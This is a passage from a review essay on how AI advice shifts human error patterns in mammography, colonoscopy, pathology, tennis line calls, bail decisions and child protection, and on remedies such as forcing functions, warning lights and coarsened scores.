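None of these studies varied the AI's accuracy, the sorting of cases and the number of readers separately, so they can't show how much each contributed. Their results also depend on the threshold the manufacturer or clinic sets for the AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities look low partly because the study followed women for 39 months, which gave more cancers time to appear and count as missed. When the researchers ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold because the data differed enough from the old mammograms. The balance between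 missed cancers and false positives in one trial may therefore not hold in another clinic.

### Cancers that would never have caused harm

*Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. She goes through treatment she didn't need, but the detection counts as a true positive and raises sensitivity, so it appears as a correct result in a table of false positives and false negatives.

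The Swedish results are consistent with some overdiagnosis. If the AI had found only cancers that would otherwise have appeared within two years, the 76 extra cancers found at screening should have meant roughly 76 fewer interval cancers. There were 11 fewer, and that difference could be due to chance. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval implies only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have appeared after those two years, or never.

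Finding a cancer several years early may save a life, so the gap between 76 and 11 isn't a count of overdiagnosed women. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Hernström and colleagues emphasise that using AI did not increase detection of low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, and these tend to grow slowly. Women in the AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), although Gommers and colleagues report these comparisons only descriptively.

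The concern about overdiagnosis is greater in Germany. After adjustment, radiologists using AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women, and about 0.6 of that was carcinoma in situ. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. When Eisemann and colleagues published, PRAIM had no results on interval cancers, so they could not calculate a full false negative rate for either group. The next screening rounds in both countries should help show whether AI is finding cancers earlier, in which case fewer should turn up later in the women it helped to screen. If the total stays higher, overdiagnosis becomes the likelier explanation.

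### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and usually removes any she finds. The growths that matter are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer, and especially advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal. Removing a growth counts as a yes, and it is a false positive if the growth could never have become cancer.

Computer-aided detection, which highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, increases both true and false positives. Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*, combined the results of 44 randomised trials involving about 36,000 patients. Doctors found 0.98 adenomas per colonoscopy with the software and 0.78 without it. With the software, they also removed almost two extra harmless growths in every ten colonoscopies, or nearly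 one extra false positive for each extra adenoma. The number of advanced growths per colonoscopy barely changed (0.16 with the software and 0.15 without), although the share of patients with at least one rose from 11.5% to 12.7%. Most of the additional adenomas were therefore unlikely to become cancer soon. Much longer trials would be needed to show whether finding them prevents deaths.

Doctors may also come to depend on the highlights. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI for some of their colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after. If the patients were similar, doctors were missing more adenomas (more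 false negatives).

The drop is worrying, but loss of skill is only one explanation. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382 in total), so doctors may have been more rushed or seen patients with fewer growths. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the colonoscopies done with AI in that period, also below the earlier rate, so something other than their unaided skill may have changed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though long enough for them to get used to waiting for the AI to highlight growths.

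### Changes of diagnosis in lung pathology

Screening trials show what happens to real patients over months of ordinary work, with cancer at its usual rate and AI errors that occur naturally. They can also reveal harms that appear years later. But they can't show what the same radiologist would have decided about the same woman without AI, or detect a missed cancer that has not yet caused symptoms. Studies with stored cases can do both, because the researchers know the right answers and can have each person read every case with and without AI.

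In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists each diagnose 658 cases once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart and in random order. The tasks included telling benign from malignant tissue and identifying where a tumour had started. With AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and the median time per case fell from 95 seconds to 76. The pathologist was wrong without AI and right with it in 9.1% of the 5,264 pairs of readings, and right without AI but wrong with it in 0.6% (32 pairs).

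Even that 0.6% overstates how often the AI misled pathologists. In 20 of the 32 pairs, the AI's answer was right, so the pathologist went wrong for some other reason, perhaps because people don't always give the same diagnosis twice. In the other 12, the pathologist replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one.

Harm was rare mainly because the AI was right 97.7% of the time. When it was wrong, pathologists ended up with its wrong answer in 93 of 120 readings (77.5%). Guo and colleagues describe this as adopting the AI's error, but in 81 of those 93 readings the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. The 34 readings in which the pathologist was right alone and the AI was wrong are more useful. Pathologists kept the right answer in 22 of them, a relative self-reliance of 65%, almost the same as in Chanda's study of dermatology. In another 797 readings, the pathologist was wrong alone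 and the AI was right, and pathologists reached the right answer with AI in 473 of these (59%).

On the cases the AI got wrong, pathologists were right only 28% of the time working alone and 22% of the time with AI. These real errors therefore reduced accuracy much less than the wrong suggestions planted in mammograms. As in several earlier experiments, the pathologists lost more by not following good advice than by following bad advice. Of the 438 wrong diagnoses they made with AI, 344 came on cases where the AI had been right.

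Guo and colleagues don't separate false positives from false negatives, even for the benign-or-malignant task, so the trial can't show whether AI shifted pathologists towards either. The mix of cases in that task also doesn't match ordinary practice. Of the 99 cases, 46 were malignant, and pathologists had originally found all 99 uncertain. The AI was right on 98% of them, but on only about 93% of 271 consecutive patients who needed the same kind of diagnosis during surgery. Pathologists who rely on it in a hospital would therefore get wrong advice more often than those in the trial did.

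## Field evidence from courts, child protection and tennis

In professional tennis, cameras record where each ball lands, so researchers can check every call, including undisputed ones. Doctors, by contrast, may wait years to learn that they missed a cancer. In courts and child protection, nobody can see what would have happened if the judge or social worker had acted differently, so researchers have no comparable record to check decisions against.

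### Line calls before and after Hawk-Eye

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs a ball's path with a reported average error of 3.6 millimetres. From March 2006, players at a growing number of tournaments could challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye check it. They had two or three challenges per set and kept any that succeeded. A large screen showed Hawk-Eye's result to the whole stadium, and that result replaced the officials' call if the two differed.

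Tennis officials called the ball before seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so the system was used to review their calls rather than advise them. Automation bias therefore can't explain a change in their original calls. The officials could react only to the prospect of being corrected or to earlier corrections.

Hawk-Eye was already recording matches at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. The study compares 109 matches at seven of these tournaments with 589 matches at 28 tournaments that allowed challenges. The records give each ball's landing point but not the officials' call, so the researchers inferred the call from what happened next. For example, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the officials must have called it "in". Records of successful challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed.

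Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, officials without review wrongly called about 25% "in" (false positives). With review, this rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjustment for speed, score and type of match. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls (false negatives) was 4.1 points lower with review.

Neither change is statistically significant by itself under the study's strictest test. The evidence for a shift comes from comparing the two sides of the line. The change just outside the line exceeded the average change over the first 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points (confidence interval 1.7 to 25.9).

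The table covers all balls within 100 mm of the line and comes from the published counts, without adjustment.

| | No review | Review: original calls | Review: after challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (out balls called "in") | 12.4% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| False negative rate (in balls called "out") | 15.1% | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| All wrong calls | 13.9% | 12.5% | 9.0% |

In signal detection terms, d′ rose slightly, from 2.19 to 2.30, and the threshold c fell from 0.06 to −0.04. Officials went from leaning slightly towards "out" to leaning slightly towards "in". After players' challenges, both kinds of mistake were rarer than without review.

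Almog and colleagues found no sign that umpires took less care when a machine could correct them. After adjustment, the share of original calls within 100 mm of the line that were wrong was 1.1 percentage points lower with review. The standard error was 0.8 points, so the fall could be due to chance, but a large rise in mistakes is unlikely. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) described an earlier version of the study as showing that umpires made 8% fewer mistakes. The estimate is about the same size in the current version, but Almog and colleagues no longer present it as a clear improvement.

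That average combines different effects. Officials' mistake rate fell by about 2 percentage points on balls landing 20 to 100 mm from the line, for both serves and other shots. On serves within 20 mm of the line, it rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%. Extra care may help more with slower balls and easier calls. Serves averaged 150 km/h and other shots 83 km/h, and officials were probably already watching serves closely.

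### Why officials leaned towards "in"

Almog and colleagues suggest that officials wanted to avoid mistaken "out" calls because these are more awkward to correct than mistaken "in" calls. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called "in" was out, the challenger ordinarily wins the point, though on a first serve the server gets a second serve. A mistaken "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, so the chair umpire must judge whether the call affected play and either award the point or replay it. Players can dispute that ruling too, and a replayed point may end differently than the original rally would have.

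Officials moved towards mistaken "in" calls, even though challenges overturned 33.8% of these within 100 mm of the line, compared with 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. If officials had simply wanted to avoid being overruled, they would probably have moved the other way. But mistaken "in" calls were easier to put right. The shift resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's account of recommendations as defaults, in which people avoid the mistakes that have the worst consequences for them personally.

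Officials may also have learned from Hawk-Eye that they were calling too many close balls "out". The share of balls within 20 mm of the line that they called "in" rose from 42.8% before review to 49.0% with it. Research on vision suggests that people misjudge where fast-moving objects land, so some of the change could be a correction of that error. This explanation fits the lower total of mistakes reasonably well, but it doesn't fit the results for the closest serves, where correcting a bias should have reduced mistakes.

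Tournaments were not randomly chosen to get review, so other changes in tennis could have produced the shift, but several checks count against this. Balls travelled at similar speeds and landed about as close to the line in both groups of matches. Adjusting for speed, score and type of match changed the estimate for balls just outside the line only from 8.5 to 8.6 points. A senior tennis official from the time told the researchers that umpires' training and assessment had not changed, and that nobody had instructed them to call more balls "in".

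The main weakness is that only seven tournaments lacked review, and nearly all of them took place before the others. When Almog and colleagues compared only events that appear in both groups, the 14.5-point contrast shrank to 10.2 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Dropping any one event left it at 7.7 to 12.5 points, so no single tournament produced the result.

Comparisons within a match avoid this weakness. Officials became more likely to call later close balls "in" after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, and less likely to after it overturned an "in" call. The response to an overturned "out" call was 8.9 points stronger per reversal (p = 0.03), as the awkwardness explanation predicts.

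However, the difference is less clear when reversals are compared with challenges that upheld the call. In that comparison, an overturned "out" call moved later calls 11.5 points towards "in", and an overturned "in" call moved them 6.7 points towards "out". This gap could be due to chance. The evidence that officials respond to public correction is therefore stronger than the evidence that they mind one kind of correction more. Players also decide when to challenge, which could affect all these comparisons.

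The study can't show whether officials would have reacted the same way to human reviewers. Hawk-Eye is also almost never wrong at this task. People with a less reliable reviewer could reasonably dispute its corrections and might not change their decisions at all.

### When the new mix of mistakes lowers the value of review

Someone deciding whether to buy such a system might take the mistakes officials made before review and assume that challenges will correct a fixed share of them. With the correction rates above, this forecast leaves 10.2 mistakes per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line. The actual number was 9.0, because officials changed how they called. Compared with the forecast, there were 1.57 fewer uncorrected "out" mistakes per 100 balls and 0.39 more uncorrected "in" mistakes. If correcting a mistake costs nothing, the value of review therefore differs from the forecast by

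1.57 × cost of a mistaken "out" call − 0.39 × cost of a mistaken "in" call.

This is negative when a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call. Review is then worth less than the forecast suggested, although it still leaves fewer mistakes of both kinds than no review.

Almog and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reported charge of up to $50,000 per court for a week of play and an assumed 625 close balls in that week. If both mistakes cost the same, the system pays for itself when each costs at least $1,645, compared with $2,174 under the forecast. If a mistaken "in" call costs ten times as much as a mistaken "out" call, the system pays for itself when a mistaken "out" call costs at least $435, compared with $386 under the forecast. An organiser who put the cost of a mistaken "in" call at $4,000 and a mistaken "out" call at $400 would buy the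 system based on the forecast and lose money.

These calculations use raw counts, in which original mistakes fell by 1.4 per 100 balls, so part of the benefit could be due to chance. They also assume that corrections cost nothing. If a correction costs as much as the mistake it fixes, the system is worth buying only if it makes people's original decisions more accurate.

### The selective labels problem

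Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants before trial and detains 30, and the police later arrest 14 of those released. If detention counts as a positive decision, those 14 are false negatives. The number of false positives could be anything from 0 to 30, because nobody can observe what the detained people would have done if released. This is the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision determines which cases have a known outcome. Researchers can't solve it by assuming that detained people would have behaved like similar people who were released, because the judge may have detained them for reasons missing from the data.

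Random assignment solves part of the problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing a court date, being arrested for a new crime, and being arrested for a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge received the scores and recommendation only when the case number was even, then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. The trial's first year produced 1,891 cases.

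Here, "yes" means requiring cash bail. A false positive is requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again if released on a signature bond, and a false negative is giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again. Some people pay cash bail and go home, so requiring it is not the same as detaining them.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how to compare errors that nobody can count directly. Cases were randomly assigned to be decided with or without the scores, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. When the judge gives such a person a signature bond, the good outcome can be observed, but demanding cash instead is a false positive that can't be. So if the share of people released on a signature bond who stay out of trouble, counted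 out of all cases, is one percentage point higher with the scores, the share of false positives must be one point lower.

In Imai and colleagues' published counts, 52.4% of defendants without scores received a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 53.1% of those with scores. The scores therefore reduced false positives by an estimated 0.7% of all cases. False negatives, which can be counted directly, fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of all cases. Each estimated change has a margin of error of roughly four points either way, so neither is statistically significant, but a modest effect remains possible.

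The judge did respond to the recommendations, as these figures, calculated from the published counts, show.

| Share given cash bail | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the recommendation was cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cases where the recommendation was a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, a statistically significant increase. But the shifts toward and away from cash bail cancelled out, so the total number of people given cash bail hardly changed. Someone who looked only at that total would conclude that the judge had ignored the scores.

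The recommendations, which were for cash bail in about 36% of cases, may have been too harsh to help much. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following them every time would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge did, with no clear reduction in false negatives. When they gave the same information to Llama 3, an open-weight language model, its decisions were also harsher than the judge's.

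Results for particular groups are tentative. With the scores, the share of women given signature bonds rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues describe this as suggestive evidence that the scores widened an existing gap between the sexes, but they found little effect on racial differences. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either error for white or non-white defendants, or for men or women. But they estimate that following every recommendation would have produced significantly more false positives among non-white defendants, so the judge's discretion probably protected some of them.

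These interim estimates cover a single judge and only about 40% of the trial's cases. The final report, which Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, should take precedence.

### Judges who override the score

Other evidence is much less favourable to judges' discretion. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This finding and the Wisconsin result could both be right, because a score can rank defendants well even if the recommendation attached to it sets too low a threshold for bail. In that case, judges would improve on the recommendations by being more lenient overall, but would still be bad at choosing which defendants to make exceptions for.

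Risk scores can also change who goes to prison without changing the total number. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the use of these scores in sentencing for serious crimes in Virginia. According to a summary by the Harvard Data Science Initiative (HDSI, 2021), defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. The state had introduced the scores to reduce its prison population, but incarceration did not fall overall and there was no detectable gain in public safety.

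If a prison sentence counts as a positive, the scores moved positives from one group of defendants to another. Safety did not improve, which suggests that the shift did not prevent many more crimes, but selective labels make it impossible to see how many false positives it created or removed. The summary also reports racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that the judges had aims besides preventing crime, so a departure that looks like a prediction error may be a deliberate choice to show mercy.

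In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature and concludes that such tools have so far changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. That is a fair description of average effects, but averages can hide large changes in who receives which decision.

### Recommendations that protect the judge

A recommendation can change decisions without adding any information about the defendant. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) shows this with bail decisions in Kentucky, and Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023) outlines the study's design. Judges already saw each defendant's risk score. In June 2011, they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off. Researchers can therefore compare how decisions changed on either side of the cut-off while the scores stayed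 the same.

Albright found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% among defendants close to the cut-off. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 50% to 65–70% of cases would be an example. If strict bail counts as a positive, the change should reduce false positives and increase false negatives among these defendants. Albright's figures cover only the decisions, so they don't show how many of the additional lenient ones were mistakes.

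Albright argues that a recommendation protects judges from blame for visible mistakes, such as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. The theory of recommendations as defaults predicts this reaction. Here the advice favoured release, whereas in McLaughlin and Spiess's courtroom example it favoured jail, so fear of blame can shift errors in either direction, depending on what the machine recommends.

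New information about risk is unlikely to explain the results, because the scores did not change. But judges may have had a motive other than avoiding blame. They could also infer from a recommendation what level of risk the court system accepts, and some may have adjusted their own threshold out of respect for that policy. Either motive could produce the same decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges using risk scores to manage the legitimacy of their decisions, which gives some independent support to the idea that judges use recommendations to protect themselves from blame.

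Recommendations may not benefit all defendants equally. Albright's earlier study of Kentucky bail decisions, cited in Grimon and Mills's work on child protection, found that judges overrode recommendations in ways that reinforced existing biases. If judges follow lenient recommendations more often for some groups than for others, even a recommendation that ignores race can widen a racial gap.

### Risk scores in child protection

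Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to discuss reports of possible abuse or neglect and choose which families to investigate. The county investigated about 30% of reports. For a random half of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The sample contains 4,681 children.

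The score predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The predicted chance was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services and did not use race. It had no access to the current allegation, which the team heard in full before looking at the score. Workers knew this and were warned in training not to decide on the score alone. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

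In child protection, a false positive is investigating a family whose child is safe, and a false negative is failing to investigate when a child is in danger. Selective labels are a problem here too, because an investigation may prevent the harm that would have shown it was needed. Grimon and Mills therefore compared the two groups' later hospital visits, which the state records whether or not a family was investigated.

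| Hospital outcome, per child | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Visits linked to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Admissions with a maltreatment diagnosis | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

An index combining six such outcomes fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

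The teams investigated about as many families with the score as without it. When the number of investigations is fixed, false positives and false negatives rise or fall together. Moving one investigation from a safe child to a child in danger removes one of each. Grimon and Mills found that investigations increased among children who came to harm and decreased among healthier ones. If the lower injury rates reflect better choices about whom to investigate, both errors fell. The teams would then have become better at telling cases apart, without a change of threshold like the one in tennis.

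The teams did not achieve this by following the score. Children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before, and investigation rates barely varied with the score in both groups. There are good reasons for this pattern. The current allegation often determines whether the agency investigates, since the law requires it to investigate some allegations whatever the family's history. The agency had also investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the past year, so another visit might have added little.

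Grimon and Mills think the score changed what the teams paid attention to. Workers could already look up almost everything the model used, but finding it took time. Once the score summarized the history, the teams seem to have talked more about who lived in the household and what had changed since earlier reports. The benefits were largest in complicated cases, including those where workers had written that they were unsure. The discussions did not become significantly shorter, although people in laboratory studies sometimes put in less effort when a machine advised them.

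This explanation rests on an analysis of the teams' notes, which may not record everything that influenced a decision, but the tool's design makes the explanation plausible. The score was based on the family's history and the workers heard the allegation, so their information overlapped less than when a person and a machine read the same scan. The tool also gave no recommendation, so a worker who investigated a low-scoring family was not overriding one.

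A 21% fall in injuries is surprisingly large for a tool that left the number of investigations unchanged, and several individual results could be due to chance. However, a temporary fault kept the team from seeing the scores of 11% of the children assigned one, and these children did no better than children who were not assigned a score, which supports the main finding. Repeat reports and foster care placements did not detectably change, though the trial was too small to measure placements well. A similar trial elsewhere, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, was disrupted during the pandemic and was too small to show whether children were safer.

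The clearest effect by race was on Black children with below-median scores. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate them than other children at similar risk, but the rates were about the same when teams had the score. Grimon and Mills found no sign that these children came to more harm when teams had the score, which suggests that many of the extra investigations had been false positives. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the researchers could have missed a real increase in harm.

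Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and family income also shrank, by an estimated 50% to 80%, but these changes could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported them as highly significant because of a problem with a statistical command, which the researchers have since corrected.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. In their simulations, automatic decisions would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. Letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical, so the trial did not test it, and this conclusion depends more on assumptions than the hospital results do.

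## Tests of remedies and what they imply for deployment

Grimon and Mills could only simulate what would have happened if the risk score alone had determined decisions. Many studies omit that comparison and test only whether people do better with a machine than without one. That test is too easy where the machine could decide alone. An organisation that has that choice should first find out whether a person with advice does better than either the person or the machine alone.

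### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The 0.64 may be too high, because journals appeared to favour studies in which AI helped.

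In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One study used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

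*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's successor project, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI by itself. The team checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied so much between studies that neither average is much use for predicting what would happen at a particular hospital or bank.

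A loss is not inevitable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they did better than they did alone even on questions GPT-4o could not solve by itself.

All these averages can hide a shift in the kinds of errors made. Many of the experiments in the 2024 analysis measured only overall accuracy, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend composite measures that include the expected consequences of each kind of error. To see why, suppose that in the invented example of 1,000 cases, the machine alone has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%.

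| | Person alone | Person with advice | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives (of 100 positives) | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| False positives (of 900 negatives) | 45 | 54 | 9 |
| All errors | 75 | 59 | 49 |

The machine alone is more accurate than a person with advice, but it misses 40 positive cases, while the person misses five. Few clinics would choose the machine alone if those cases were cancers.

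### Putting a price on each error

Advice in this example prevents 25 false negatives and adds 9 false positives. It therefore pays if

25 × cost of a false negative > 9 × cost of a false positive,

which is true unless one false positive costs more than about 2.8 false negatives. Choosing the person with advice over the machine alone prevents 35 false negatives and adds 45 false positives, so it pays if a false negative costs more than about 1.3 false positives. Below that ratio the machine should decide alone. The person alone is never the cheapest option here. Even where false positives are so costly that advice makes her decisions worse, the machine would do better than either.

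These break-even points depend on the base rate. For any change that lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate, the highest acceptable cost of a false positive, counted in false negatives, is

(base rate × fall in false negative rate) / [(1 − base rate) × rise in false positive rate].

If advice lowers the false negative rate by 25 percentage points and raises the false positive rate by 1 point, then at a base rate of 10% it prevents about 2.8 false negatives for each false positive it adds. At a base rate of 1%, it prevents only about 0.25, so it is worth using only if a false positive does less than about a quarter as much harm as a false negative. A clinic that sees mostly healthy people therefore can't rely on favourable results from a specialist hospital.

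The threshold for raising an alert should also depend on how harmful each kind of error is. If a system acted alone on well-calibrated probabilities, and a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag cases with a probability above 10%. That threshold may be wrong when a person reviews the alerts, because the reviewer will dismiss some correct alerts as well as some false ones. The organisation should instead test the system with its reviewers at several thresholds, count the errors in the final decisions, weight each kind by its harm and choose the threshold with the lowest total. It should agree on the weights before seeing any results, because afterwards people can easily choose weights that favour the system they prefer.

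### Deciding before seeing the advice

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that makes people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them online with 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the simplest designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then revise it. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the table combines them.

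| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

(The third row is calculated from the others and is approximate.) The table shows both ways of misusing advice, although choosing among ten ingredients produces no false positives or false negatives. Forcing reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions. It also seems to have made them reject more right ones: when the suggestion was right, 33% ended up with a wrong answer instead of 28%. The two effects nearly cancelled out.

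Whether forcing helps therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people responded in the same way to a better system, forcing would have no net effect on accuracy at an AI error rate of about 21%. At 5%, it would lower accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points. These figures are only a rough guide because the estimated loss in accuracy when the AI is right is imprecise. Still, forcing may not help with a more accurate AI, even though it helped with one that was wrong a quarter of the time.

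Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, which is true of the strictest measure, where participants had to choose both the right ingredient and the best substitute. But when the AI was wrong, forcing raised success on the ingredient alone from 8% to 29% among these people and from 9% to 26% among the rest. Participants who trusted and liked a system more also did worse on the cases it got wrong, so user satisfaction in a pilot is a poor measure of safety.

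Later tests with doctors give little reason to expect much benefit from having people decide before seeing the AI's advice. In Pesapane's study, radiologists often abandoned correct readings for the AI's wrong ones even after committing to their own. In Everett's study, clinicians scored no better when the AI gave the second opinion than when it gave the first.

People may also reject correct advice because the machine makes mistakes that look foolish to them. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, compared decision aids that were equally accurate but erred on different cases. Some failed on questions most people find hard, others on questions most people get right. The 901 participants across their studies estimated ages or predicted reoffending or dating choices. When an aid disagreed with them, they were more likely to take its advice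 if it made human-like errors. The aids with unusual errors still improved accuracy slightly more, because they could correct more human mistakes, but the improvement fell further short of what was possible. An organisation that picks a model because it errs on different cases from staff should expect them to reject more of its good advice.

### Warning lights

After finding that flawed advice misled physicians with AI training, Qazi's group tested a way to warn them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the group gave 72 such physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Some physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for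 each case.

The light reflected how confident three language models were in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were 100% confident, and orange in between. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

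That score combines all six cases, so it doesn't separate the warnings' effect on following wrong advice from their effect on rejecting right advice. A gain of 15 points on the flawed cases and no change on the others would produce about this result, but so would a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the others. If the second pattern occurred, the warnings would lower physicians' scores when the assistant was rarely wrong. The registration included a planned comparison by colour of light, which could help distinguish these possibilities.

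The light also gave physicians the opinion of three more models, in addition to reminding them to be careful, and that opinion might be its main benefit. But models tend to fail on the same cases, so other models may spot errors that researchers planted more easily than errors a language model makes naturally. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which was checking advice from ChatGPT-5.1. A green light on a shared mistake could reassure physicians who would otherwise have noticed it, as unmarked mammograms seem to have reassured radiologists. Hospitals should therefore test such lights on the assistant's own errors.

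### Coarser scores

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) explains how a less informative score can lead to better decisions if people misread the full one. Suppose a perfectly rational loan officer would approve an application with a score of 55%, but a real one approves only at 65% or above. If the system reports only that the score is above 50%, a 55% applicant looks the same as a 90% one, and the officer approves both. The cut-off should be roughly the score at which someone with no other information would switch from no to yes.

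Dreyfuss and Hoong asked 150 loan specialists to approve applicants they expected to repay. Some had no AI, some saw the AI's exact score, and others saw only whether the score was above 30%, 50% or 70%. A false positive here is a loan that the borrower does not repay on time, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. Each correct decision earned the same bonus, which made 50% the best cut-off in theory. Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% were right 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more often than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those with the exact score.

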